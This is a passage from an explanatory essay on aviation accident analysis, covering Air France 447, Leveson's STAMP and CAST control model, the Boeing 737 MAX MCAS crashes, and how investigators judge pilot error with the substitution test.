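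Oliver and colleagues use the loss of Air France 447 to explain what safety researchers call the "paradox of almost totally safe systems". Measures that keep a system within its limits also deprive its operators of experience near those limits, which makes them worse at handling a disturbance. Bainbridge made a related argument about process plants in 1983. Oliver and colleagues add that protection can reduce experience even when it works perfectly, because it prevents the minor scares from which people learn where the danger lies.

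The paper also cites accident statistics. Most kinds of aviation accident have become rarer, partly because of automation, but accidents in which a crew loses control of the aircraft have not declined in the same way. Between 2010 and 2014, 37 fatal accidents of this kind killed 1,242 people, 43 per cent of all deaths in fatal accidents in that period. These numbers are consistent with the paradox but do not establish it. The share due to loss of control would also have risen if automation had prevented many other accidents and had no effect on loss of control.

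Evidence from the flight is also mixed. The flying pilot had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and long-haul pilots fly very little by hand in between. This fits the idea that his skill had faded. But the BEA pointed to a lack of practical training in handling the aircraft at high altitude, where a wing has less margin before it stalls and large movements of the stick are dangerous, so he may never have learned the skill he needed. More hand-flying near airports would restore a faded skill, but would do little for a pilot who had never learned to fly by hand at 35,000 feet under alternate law.

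Simulators are the obvious place for pilots to learn to fly without the protections, which no airline would turn off with passengers on board, but they have limits. The BEA could simulate only the first part of the accident because its aircraft model was valid only within the range that test flights had covered. A training simulator based on the same data would have the same difficulty simulating a full stall.

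Designers' foresight is limited too. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017) says that Airbus had apparently not conceived of a crew that was unable to recognise a prolonged stall. The 60-knot rule fits this description. It makes sense if such a low reading in flight must be false, but it fails when the reading is low because the aircraft has stalled. The paper argues that better foresight is unlikely to remove all such gaps. It concludes that as long as people are the last resort in automated systems, organisations have to work at keeping them able to cope with rare events. Werfelman (2012) reported that the BEA similarly called for training changes to help crews recognise and handle unexpected developments.

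### What the BEA concluded about the crew

Critics of the investigation can easily find sentences in the BEA's final report that put the pilots at the centre. Its synopsis lists six events that led to the accident. The first is the inconsistent airspeed. In the other five, the crew made unsuitable inputs, did not connect the lost airspeed readings with the procedure, noticed the change of flight path too late and corrected it too little, did not recognise the approaching stall, and never diagnosed the stall itself. In the main text, the investigators called the flying pilot's nose-up inputs "abrupt and excessive" and described the captain as very unresponsive to his copilot's concerns.

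The BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, was equally direct when he spoke to air safety investigators in August 2012. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he said that the accident began with the blocked probes but resulted "above all" from the aircraft leaving its safe range of flight because the crew lost situation awareness. Dekker, and Salmon and colleagues, object to this kind of explanation.

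But the investigators also asked whether another crew would have done the same, and their answers depended on the behaviour. They thought any crew would have been surprised when the autopilot disconnected. They also concluded, from earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings, that failing to use the emergency procedure was not specific to this crew. They found the flying pilot's first large pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, given his surprise and lack of training at altitude, but did not say this about the pulling that followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reported that Troadec also said the same situation could have occurred with different pilots.

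The investigators also criticised the aviation industry and its regulator. Electronic Design's *Air France 477 Crash Analysis* reproduces the opening of their section on causes, where they state that the aviation community knew about the icing of Pitot probes but misunderstood it. The industry had expected pilots to diagnose a total loss of airspeed information quickly. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes another finding, that the European Aviation Safety Agency had studied earlier cases of icing and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to make airlines replace the probes. Air France had begun its own programme of modifications, which included new probes, two days before the crash.

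The BEA made 41 recommendations, all to public authorities. They cover training, cockpit design, certification, simulators, airline oversight, and search and rescue. The BEA would have had little reason to make most of them if it had thought the accident was due to three bad pilots.

Calling the BEA's report a "pilot error" report is therefore fair only in a narrow sense. The BEA found that the pilots made serious errors without which the aircraft would probably have flown on, and its own simulation supports that. But it did not treat those errors as a sufficient explanation. Its analysis also covered the silent fault screen, the unlinked sidesticks and the confusing messages, and Salmon and colleagues took all three from it. The BEA also stated that it was not assigning blame or liability, which it left to the courts.

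The label fits the synopsis better than the rest of the report. The synopsis lists six events but omits the fault screen, the sidesticks and the regulator's decision on the probes. A NASA Safety Center case study, *The Loss of Air France Flight 447* (2012), shows how much the layout of such a list matters. It gives the crew's errors as the immediate causes, but describes their inputs as a response to a cascade of prompts from the aircraft's systems. On the same page, it names the design of those systems and the pilots' training as underlying issues.

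## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents as failures of control

The studies of Air France 447 trace information through one cockpit and then consider the manufacturer, the airline and the regulator. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes all of them in the same terms by treating an accident as a failure of control, whether the controller is a computer, a pilot or a government agency. Her model can be applied to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board. Both times, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

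### Safety constraints, controllers and process models

The basic concept in Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is the safety constraint, a limit that a system must stay within to be safe. One of her examples is that the power must never be on while an access door is open. A controller is any person, program or organisation that issues commands to keep a system within its limits. A controller needs a goal, a way of acting on what it controls, feedback about the current state, and a process model, which represents that state and how it can change.

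A thermostat's process model can be a single number, the temperature at its sensor. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the thermostat turns off the heating in a cold house. Every part works as designed, but the process model no longer matches the temperature of the house. A pilot who supervises automation needs two process models, one of the aircraft and one of the automation. Leveson cites surveys that found many operators of advanced systems did not understand how their automation worked.

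Her example of an accident with no broken part comes from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers' instructions were that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged. It did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. More reliable parts would not have prevented this. The plant lacked a constraint that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters, which would require the software to open the water valve first.

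Most controllers have other controllers above them. An airline's managers set procedures for its pilots, a regulator sets rules for the airline, and a legislature decides the regulator's powers and budget. Leveson calls this hierarchy the control structure. Rules and commands pass down, and test results, complaints and accident reports pass up as feedback. She draws one hierarchy for developing a product and another for operating it. The two hierarchies need to communicate, because a manufacturer has to tell its customers what it assumed about them in its safety analysis, and the customers have to report how the product behaves in use.

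Older models describe an accident as a chain of events, each leading to the next. The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model pictures a system's defences as slices of cheese whose holes are weaknesses such as poor training, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson objects to event chains because the analyst chooses where they start and what connects the links. In 1995 an American Airlines jet turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot entered "R" in the navigation computer for a radio beacon called Rozo and the computer selected a different beacon. She lists seven explanations of that link, including an unchecked entry, a chart that did not match the computer's labels, and the airline's training. Each fully explains the events, so an investigator who wants someone to blame can stop at the pilot. Her objection has less force against the Swiss cheese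 model, which already directs attention to management. But that model suggests that accidents are coincidences, whereas Leveson, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, thinks major accidents often happen because an organisation drifts steadily towards danger under pressure to cut costs.

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the method for investigating an accident with this model. It aims to move from asking "who" to asking "why". The analyst first names the loss, the hazard behind it and the constraints that should have prevented it. The analyst next sets out the events, draws the control structure as it stood at the time and examines the physical equipment, before working upwards through the controllers. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record for each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the circumstances that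 explain those actions, and the flaws in its process model.

Hindsight is as much of a problem here as with missing transactions, because an analyst can always name a constraint that would have prevented the loss. STAMP's good fit to the accidents is therefore not evidence for the model. It is worth using only if it reveals connections between controllers that a list of separate failures would not show.

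### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it larger engines. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down in those conditions. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) states that Boeing added MCAS because certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and because Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training to switch.

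MCAS worked by trimming the aircraft. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing at the tail whose angle determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall when the pilot lets go of the control column. Pilots trim by adjusting this angle, usually with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor. The column moves a different surface, the elevator. In a badly trimmed aircraft, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing on the column to fly level.

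The original version of MCAS followed these rules:

1. It acted only with the autopilot off, the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack above a threshold that depended on speed.
2. It then trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, which takes a little over nine seconds at the motor's normal rate.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
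4. The pilots could stop or reverse it with their trim switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they finished, it trimmed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight-control computers. Each computer read the sensor on its own side, and the computer running MCAS alternated from flight to flight. MCAS therefore relied on a single sensor during any one flight and did not compare its reading with the other sensor's.

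In the early design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed more correction at low speed. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two activations without correction were now enough to move it to its full nose-down position.

### Two flights with a false reading

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one for the whole flight. KNKT concluded that a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor, which an engineer had fitted the day before. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The false reading also made the captain's displayed speed and altitude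 lower than the first officer's, and the differences triggered alerts.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, but MCAS acted again about five seconds after they finished, and they countered that too. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few activations, which came after the captain had passed the controls to the first officer. By then, holding the nose up took more than 100 pounds of pull on the column, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the day before.

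On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly reversed this, but about five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, which disconnect the trim motor, and then apparently used them.

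Disconnecting the electric trim motor stopped MCAS but left the nose heavy, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight recorder shows two brief nose-up movements of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the pilots had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived. How far the crew departed from the correct procedure is disputed.

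### Why the software and the pilots worked against each other

In STAMP's terms, MCAS was a controller with a false process model. The angle of attack it received was about 20 degrees too high on one flight and 59 degrees too high on the other. The software worked as specified, and it kept pushing the nose down because the reading stayed above the threshold however far the nose dropped. The accidents only partly resemble Leveson's chemical reactor example, because a sensor gave wrong readings on each flight. One false reading need not endanger an airliner, but it did here because Boeing had let it activate a motor that could, over several cycles, push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up.

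The Lion Air pilots had a gap in their process model too. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and training, so they did not know that anything on the aircraft behaved this way. They also received poor feedback. Boeing had certified the MAX with an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety and left the fix for a later update. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel, which spins in the cockpit as the stabiliser moves. Pulling back on a 737's column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was acting.

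Each time the pilots used the trim switches to correct the aircraft, they reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 2, the aircraft would be 4 degrees out of trim after eight rounds, even though the pilot had responded to every activation. KNKT found that the crew could prevent this build-up by trimming all the way back each time, by no longer using the trim switches at all, or by turning off the motor with the cutout switches. Few pilots would think of the second option, since trimming is the ordinary response to a heavy control column.

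The control model shows how the design connected the false sensor reading to the first officer's insufficient trimming, which a list of failures would record as separate entries. A partial correction helps somewhat with most faults, but here it caused the fault to start again.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner must list what could go wrong with each function and rate every hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it would be rare and might reduce control or redundancy or add to the crew's workload.

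A hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required Boeing to do two further studies. One examines the effects of each part's possible failure, and the other starts with an accident and identifies the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT believed that the first study would have revealed the danger of relying on a single sensor.

The rating also limits how often a failure may occur, to once in 100,000 flight hours for a major hazard and once in ten million for a hazardous one. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the Lion Air crash. Each aircraft had two sensors, so KNKT put the failure rate at one in a million hours, which is acceptable for a major hazard but not for a hazardous one. But a single failure is weak evidence for a rate. KNKT also reports 25 stick shaker activations around take-off, mostly from faulty sensors, in more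 than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in ten million, right at the stricter limit. The severity of a failure is therefore a stronger argument against the single sensor than its frequency.

Boeing judged the severity by predicting what pilots would do. According to the NTSB, it made four main assumptions, which it applied to all its models and which followed guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

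- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by retrimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing tested its predictions in a flight simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a cause, such as a false angle-of-attack reading, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude alerts. They had one clear symptom to recognise, whereas the accident crews had to pick out the stabiliser movement from several symptoms.

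The simulator tests in Boeing's hazard assessment also never let MCAS move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, according to KNKT. The NTSB reports that Boeing's pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after a revision of MCAS in March 2016 and kept the same rating. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each movement as it came.

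FAA guidance led Boeing to expect pilots to respond within three seconds. On the Lion Air flight, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had finished, ten seconds after it began. KNKT found this understandable because he was reacting to the force on the column and had already dealt with it by pulling. The first assumption was partly right, at least at the start, and the third was wrong. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447, where a series of fault messages had hidden the lost airspeed.

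Regulators had known about this weakness in their methods for years. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that manufacturers had no way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

### What Boeing told the regulator and the pilots

Starting in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences between the MAX and the older 737. It argued that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it in normal flying, and that existing procedures would cover a malfunction. The FAA accepted the proposal without recording the reasons in formal minutes. KNKT found that, in their discussions, Boeing and the FAA had not considered a fault like the one on the Lion Air flight.

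Boeing's decisions to have MCAS rely on a single sensor and to leave it out of the pilot manuals each made the other riskier. Relying on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots would promptly recognise a malfunction, and a description of MCAS in the manuals would have helped them do so. Reviewers who assessed the design and the training separately could easily miss this dependence.

The FAA itself had incomplete information about MCAS. When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, it briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated one description of the system, but it did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the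 flight controls. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that, because MCAS had been removed from the draft manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training also did not fully understand the function and could not judge what training pilots needed.

Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff make some approvals on its behalf, and a small FAA office oversees them. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate in this way and that this need not reduce safety. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and did too little, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical matters, and the panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

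The table sets out the main findings on the Lion Air accident in CAST's format, leaving out the circumstances of each controller.

| Controller | Safety responsibility | Unsafe action | Flaw in the process model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCAS | Lower the nose at a high angle of attack | Trimmed nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight | Angle of attack about 20 degrees too high |
| Pilots | Keep the aircraft in trim and deal with faults | Did not fully counter the last activations | No knowledge of MCAS or of the false angle of attack |
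| Boeing | Find and control hazards in the design | Relied on one sensor and left MCAS out of the manuals | Expected pilots to recognise the fault and trim it out |
| FAA | Check the design and the training | Accepted the rating and the omission | Incomplete knowledge of how MCAS had changed |

Accidents also provide feedback to the control structure, and Boeing and the FAA responded to the Lion Air crash within days. On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim caused by a false angle of attack. The next day the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. It also began working with Boeing on new software. Until that was ready, safety still depended on the assumption that had just failed, that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. The FAA did not ground the aircraft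 until 13 March 2019, after the Ethiopian crash.

The redesign added the missing constraints to the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can never trim the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. The first two safety issues in the FAA's (2021) review of the aircraft were the reliance on a single sensor and the reset that produced repeated commands.

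### Rose's four limits of safety assessment

Most analyses of the accidents identify Boeing's wrong assumptions, but fewer address why a long and detailed safety assessment did not detect them. Rodrigo Lopes Rose investigated this by applying CAST to both flights in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. He found four limitations in the industry's standard guidelines for developing aircraft and assessing their safety, which rest largely on techniques from the mid-twentieth century.

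The guidelines give little attention to how people behave. In slides presenting the work, Rose quotes a passage saying the assessment process assumes that crews and maintenance staff "follow documented procedures in foreseeable operating conditions". Engineers use such assumptions to decide how severe a failure would be, and use that severity to decide how much protection the design needs. If they are wrong about how pilots will behave, they can therefore leave out a sensor that the design needs.

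The guidelines also don't offer a systematic way to find assumptions that nobody has noticed. Engineers tend to write down the assumptions they have some doubt about and leave out the ones they take for granted. Boeing recorded its assumption that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, but not its further assumption that an MCAS fault would look like continuous nose-down trim.

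Boeing had relied on a procedure that would have worked, but its wording did not match what the pilots were seeing. The procedure applied when unwanted trim movement "occurs continuously". MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds and stopped. The pilots could reverse the movement with their switches, and MCAS then stayed inactive for five seconds. The procedure also ended if the runaway stopped after the pilots disengaged the autopilot, so a pilot who reached this step during a pause could reasonably conclude that the fault was over. KNKT likewise found that the MCAS fault did not look like a typical runaway.

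Rose's third limit concerns accidents that do not begin with a failed part. The standard methods combine the probabilities of failures, but it is hard to give a meaningful probability to a design error, a maintenance mistake or two functions that interfere with each other while both work as intended. The guidelines ask engineers to check for design errors, with questions such as whether each requirement is correct and verifiable. Rose objects that these questions do not lead engineers, step by step, to challenge their assumptions about the system.

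The methods also handle feedback loops poorly. The loop between MCAS and the trim switches depended on timing and repetition, which a diagram of independent failures does not show. Under the guidelines, engineers should combine a failure with another event during a flight only if the two are independent. Boeing rated an MCAS fault as major in the normal range of flight and hazardous in a wider range. Rose asks whether the fault is independent of the aircraft leaving its normal range, since an unwanted MCAS activation can itself push the aircraft out of that range.

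Rose then tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which uses the same accident model to look for hazards before anything has gone wrong. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that it searches for unsafe interactions between working components as well as for failures. Rose found that STPA helped to identify new assumptions, check assumptions about how people would respond, and analyse circular causes. This is encouraging, but he already knew the faults of the systems he applied it to. A better test would give the original design to engineers who had never heard of the accidents and see whether they found the intermittent runaway. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) extends the criticism of older methods to industrial safety in general, where most of the tools are 50 to 70 years old.

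### Three official accounts

KNKT, the Joint Authorities Technical Review and a committee of the US Congress examined the same aircraft for different purposes. KNKT's safety investigation of the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, studied only the certification of the flight controls. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) and received about 600,000 pages of records. All three found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about pilots and that the FAA had not supervised the company well enough.

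KNKT and the panel differ on whether Boeing broke the rules. KNKT wrote that the reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements, though it also found that Boeing had not submitted some required documents. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for approving changes to an existing aircraft, which does not require them to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. But Boeing had spread its account of MCAS over so many documents that the panel found it hard to tell whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance, and some members wanted the FAA to recheck compliance with three regulations.

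The House committee noted that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules, and took two crashes of a "compliant airplane" as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The crashes show that approval did not guarantee safety. They don't show by themselves whether the rules were inadequate or Boeing and the FAA applied them badly, which matters because new rules would not fix bad application. The panel argued more cautiously that rules cannot anticipate every interaction in a complex aircraft, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

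The House report goes furthest in explaining why people acted as they did. It describes pressure to keep up production, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and an FAA that had become too close to the company it regulated. A CAST analysis is meant to include this kind of context. But the committee also states that Boeing and the FAA "failed". CAST is meant to avoid such judgements, though a legislature has reason to make them because it holds agencies to account. KNKT says little about motives. The panel mentions a shortage of FAA staff and poor communication, and attributes accidents in general to human limitations, including people's limited ability to foresee what might happen.

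Of the three, KNKT wrote the most about the people who repaired, maintained and flew the aircraft. Its first five contributing factors concern the design, the certification, the manuals and the missing alert. The next three are the miscalibrated sensor, an installation test that may not have been done properly, and the previous crew's incomplete entry in the maintenance log. The ninth is that the accident crew did not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls effectively. KNKT attributed this both to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating, which instructors had already noted in the pilots' training.

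## How much the crew's own performance explains

KNKT's last contributing factor, that the Lion Air crew did not manage the emergency effectively, could describe what the pilots did or explain why the aircraft crashed. The term "operator error" is ambiguous in the same way.

The term "operator error" can describe an action that departed from what the situation needed. The flying pilot of Air France 447 made an error in this sense, whatever his reasons, when he held his stick back while the aircraft needed its nose lowered. The term can also be used to explain an accident. It then means that the accident happened because of something about the particular operators, such as weak skills or poor teamwork, so others in their place would probably have avoided it.

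According to the FAA's handbook for pilots, which the NTSB quotes in its study of the 737 MAX, people have historically used "pilot error" for accidents in which a pilot's action or decision was the cause or a contributing factor. By that definition, a crash counts as pilot error even if every pilot in the airline would have done the same thing.

### The substitution test

The substitution test separates the two senses. The investigator asks whether another operator with comparable training, knowing only what the first one knew, would have done the same. If so, the action may still have been an error, but it reveals little about the person, and replacing or retraining only that person will not prevent the next accident.

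During the Air France investigation, the BEA asked its human factors group to judge whether each of the crew's reactions was specific to that crew, common to Air France's crews or common to crews in general. Possible answers ranged from "certainly" to "certainly not". The BEA wanted to know because the right remedy depends partly on the answer.

How much a crew's performance explains depends on which other pilots the crew is compared with. Suppose a first officer with 300 flying hours freezes in an emergency. Another first officer with 300 hours might well freeze too, while one with 5,000 might not. The first comparison points to the airline's decision to put a beginner in that seat, and the second to the beginner's lack of experience. Both are correct, so investigators have to state which comparison they are making.

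It is also better to ask about each action separately than about the whole accident, because a crew may do five things that anyone would have done and a sixth that almost nobody would. Records of real crews in similar trouble are much better evidence than an imagined replacement crew, which tends to behave as the investigator expects.

### Thirteen earlier flights that lost their airspeed

In its investigation of Air France 447, the BEA studied thirteen earlier events in which an Airbus A330 or A340 had lost its airspeed readings or shown false ones in cruise, and for which it had both crew reports and recorded data. Four were Air France flights, and the others belonged to Qatar Airways, TAM, Northwest and Air Caraïbes Atlantique.

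These crews faced much the same problem as the crew of Air France 447, in cloud and turbulence between 34,000 and 39,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected every time, and in twelve cases the controls stayed in alternate law, without the usual stall protection, for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings lasted three minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Air France 447's left-hand display.

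The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure, or even the first steps that pilots are supposed to know by heart. The crews did not switch off the flight directors or try to set the recommended nose angle of five degrees. When the automatic thrust control disconnected, the engines stayed at their last setting, in five cases for more than a minute. Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed, and two of those thought the angle-of-attack readings were inconsistent.

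The crews survived because they did little to disturb the aircraft. The flying pilots gave priority to the flight path and either kept the nose near its cruising angle or descended, which gave them more margin before a stall. Altitude generally changed by no more than about 1,000 feet, though five crews descended on purpose, one of them by 3,500 feet.

The stall warning sounded in nine of the thirteen events. A distinct movement of the controls caused it in only one of them. The BEA also compared accounts from seventeen similar events, two of which were among the thirteen. Many of these crews had noticed the warning but tended to think it didn't fit the situation. But all five deliberate descents followed a stall warning, so some crews responded safely to an alarm that had surprised them.

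A TAM flight in November 2003 is the closest match to the first seconds of Air France 447, though the BEA left it out of the thirteen because it had no crew report. At least two of the A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet, and when the autopilot disengaged, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. Their inputs set off the stall warning several times, and they responded by pushing the nose down hard. Over the next four minutes, the load factor swung between almost 2 g and below zero, but the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

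Most of what the Air France pilots did was ordinary compared with what crews did on these other flights. Other crews also skipped the procedure and distrusted the stall warning, and at least one pulled back violently in the first moments. But no other crew kept the nose up through a long stall warning until the aircraft stalled. The Air France crew's performance therefore explains part of the accident, because their sustained pull turned an event that others had survived into a crash.

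It is harder to know how rare that reaction would be among airline pilots. If one crew in five were prone to it, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in a sample of thirteen. The sample also excludes anyone whose reaction was fatal, because it includes only crews who survived to file a report.

Even a reaction specific to this crew could have come from staffing and training rather than a personal defect. The captain had left the less experienced copilot in charge, and after the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced one took the lead without anyone saying so. The BEA found that Air France's programme did not systematically prepare copilots to stand in for a captain, and that no regulation required teamwork training for two copilots left on their own. The way the airline staffed long flights could put another pair of copilots in the same position.

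### The Lion Air flight of the day before

The comparison is even closer for the Lion Air accident, because a different crew had just flown the same aircraft with the same 20-degree sensor error. The NTSB describes that flight using recorder data and the captain's statement. It began like the accident flight, and the captain's stick shaker ran until the end of the flight. The crew countered MCAS several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself.

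The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the motor off again. This was in effect a test, and it showed where the trouble came from. The crew went through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser, and flew on to their destination trimming by hand.

A third pilot may have made the difference. *The Skill Assumption*, by van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, reports that this pilot, in the observer's seat, recognised the uncommanded trim as the greatest threat and told the other two to use the cutout switches. It suggests that he had time to see this because he was not busy controlling the aircraft. The NTSB's shorter account doesn't mention him.

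This flight is evidence that the design did not make the Lion Air crash inevitable. The crew knew nothing about MCAS and had the same controls and checklists as the crew who died the next day, but they kept the aircraft flying long enough to find a remedy that worked. The accident crew's failure to find it was therefore one of the reasons for the crash.

But the flight also counts against Boeing's safety assessment, which had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault promptly. This crew needed several MCAS activations, and perhaps the help of a third pilot in the observer's seat. The NTSB noted that the pilots' responses differed across the three MCAS flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. Airlines do not normally schedule a third pilot on a short flight, so if his help was essential, the flight does not show whether a normal crew of two could have survived the fault.

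Van Paassen and colleagues explain why recognition was so difficult using Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based behaviour, such as flying by hand; rule-based behaviour, such as running a memorised checklist; and knowledge-based behaviour, or reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. A memorised checklist is fast only if the pilot recognises its trigger almost instinctively, and that recognition is itself a skill learned through practice. A 737's ordinary speed trim system moves the trim wheel by itself for several seconds at a time, so the movement alone would not alarm anyone. MCAS trimmed in bursts, amid several other alerts.

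One of the researchers had watched recordings of pilots in a Swearingen Metro, a small turboprop whose trim sometimes ran away. The pilots knew the fault well and immediately pulled a circuit breaker to stop it. A new 737 pilot could know every step of the checklist and still lack that familiarity. By the substitution test, another crew with the same training would probably also have been slow, as the previous day's crew was.

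After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for pressure in the system that gives the control column its feel. The NTSB's account of that conversation includes neither the stick shaker nor the cutout switches. KNKT found that the maintenance log also left out the continuous stick shaker and the crew's use of the runaway stabiliser checklist, so neither the maintenance staff in Jakarta nor the next crew learned of them. If the log had included one more line describing them, the accident crew would have known what was wrong and how to stop it.

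In Salmon and colleagues' terms, the entry was an incomplete transaction. It was also a lapse by the crew, who had handled the emergency well and helped to save their flight, and it helped to endanger the next one.

### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

Official investigators disagreed about the crew's performance in the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) published its *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* in December 2022. The report attributes the loss of control to MCAS acting on one false angle-of-attack reading, and holds that recovery was impossible without an applicable procedure or appropriate training. The bureau's head, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

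The American and French agencies, the NTSB and the BEA, had both taken part in the investigation. Under Annex 13, they could comment on the draft and ask the EAIB to append any comments it did not accept. The final report appeared without the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The BEA followed a week later, complaining that the EAIB had linked to a different document from the one the BEA had asked it to attach.

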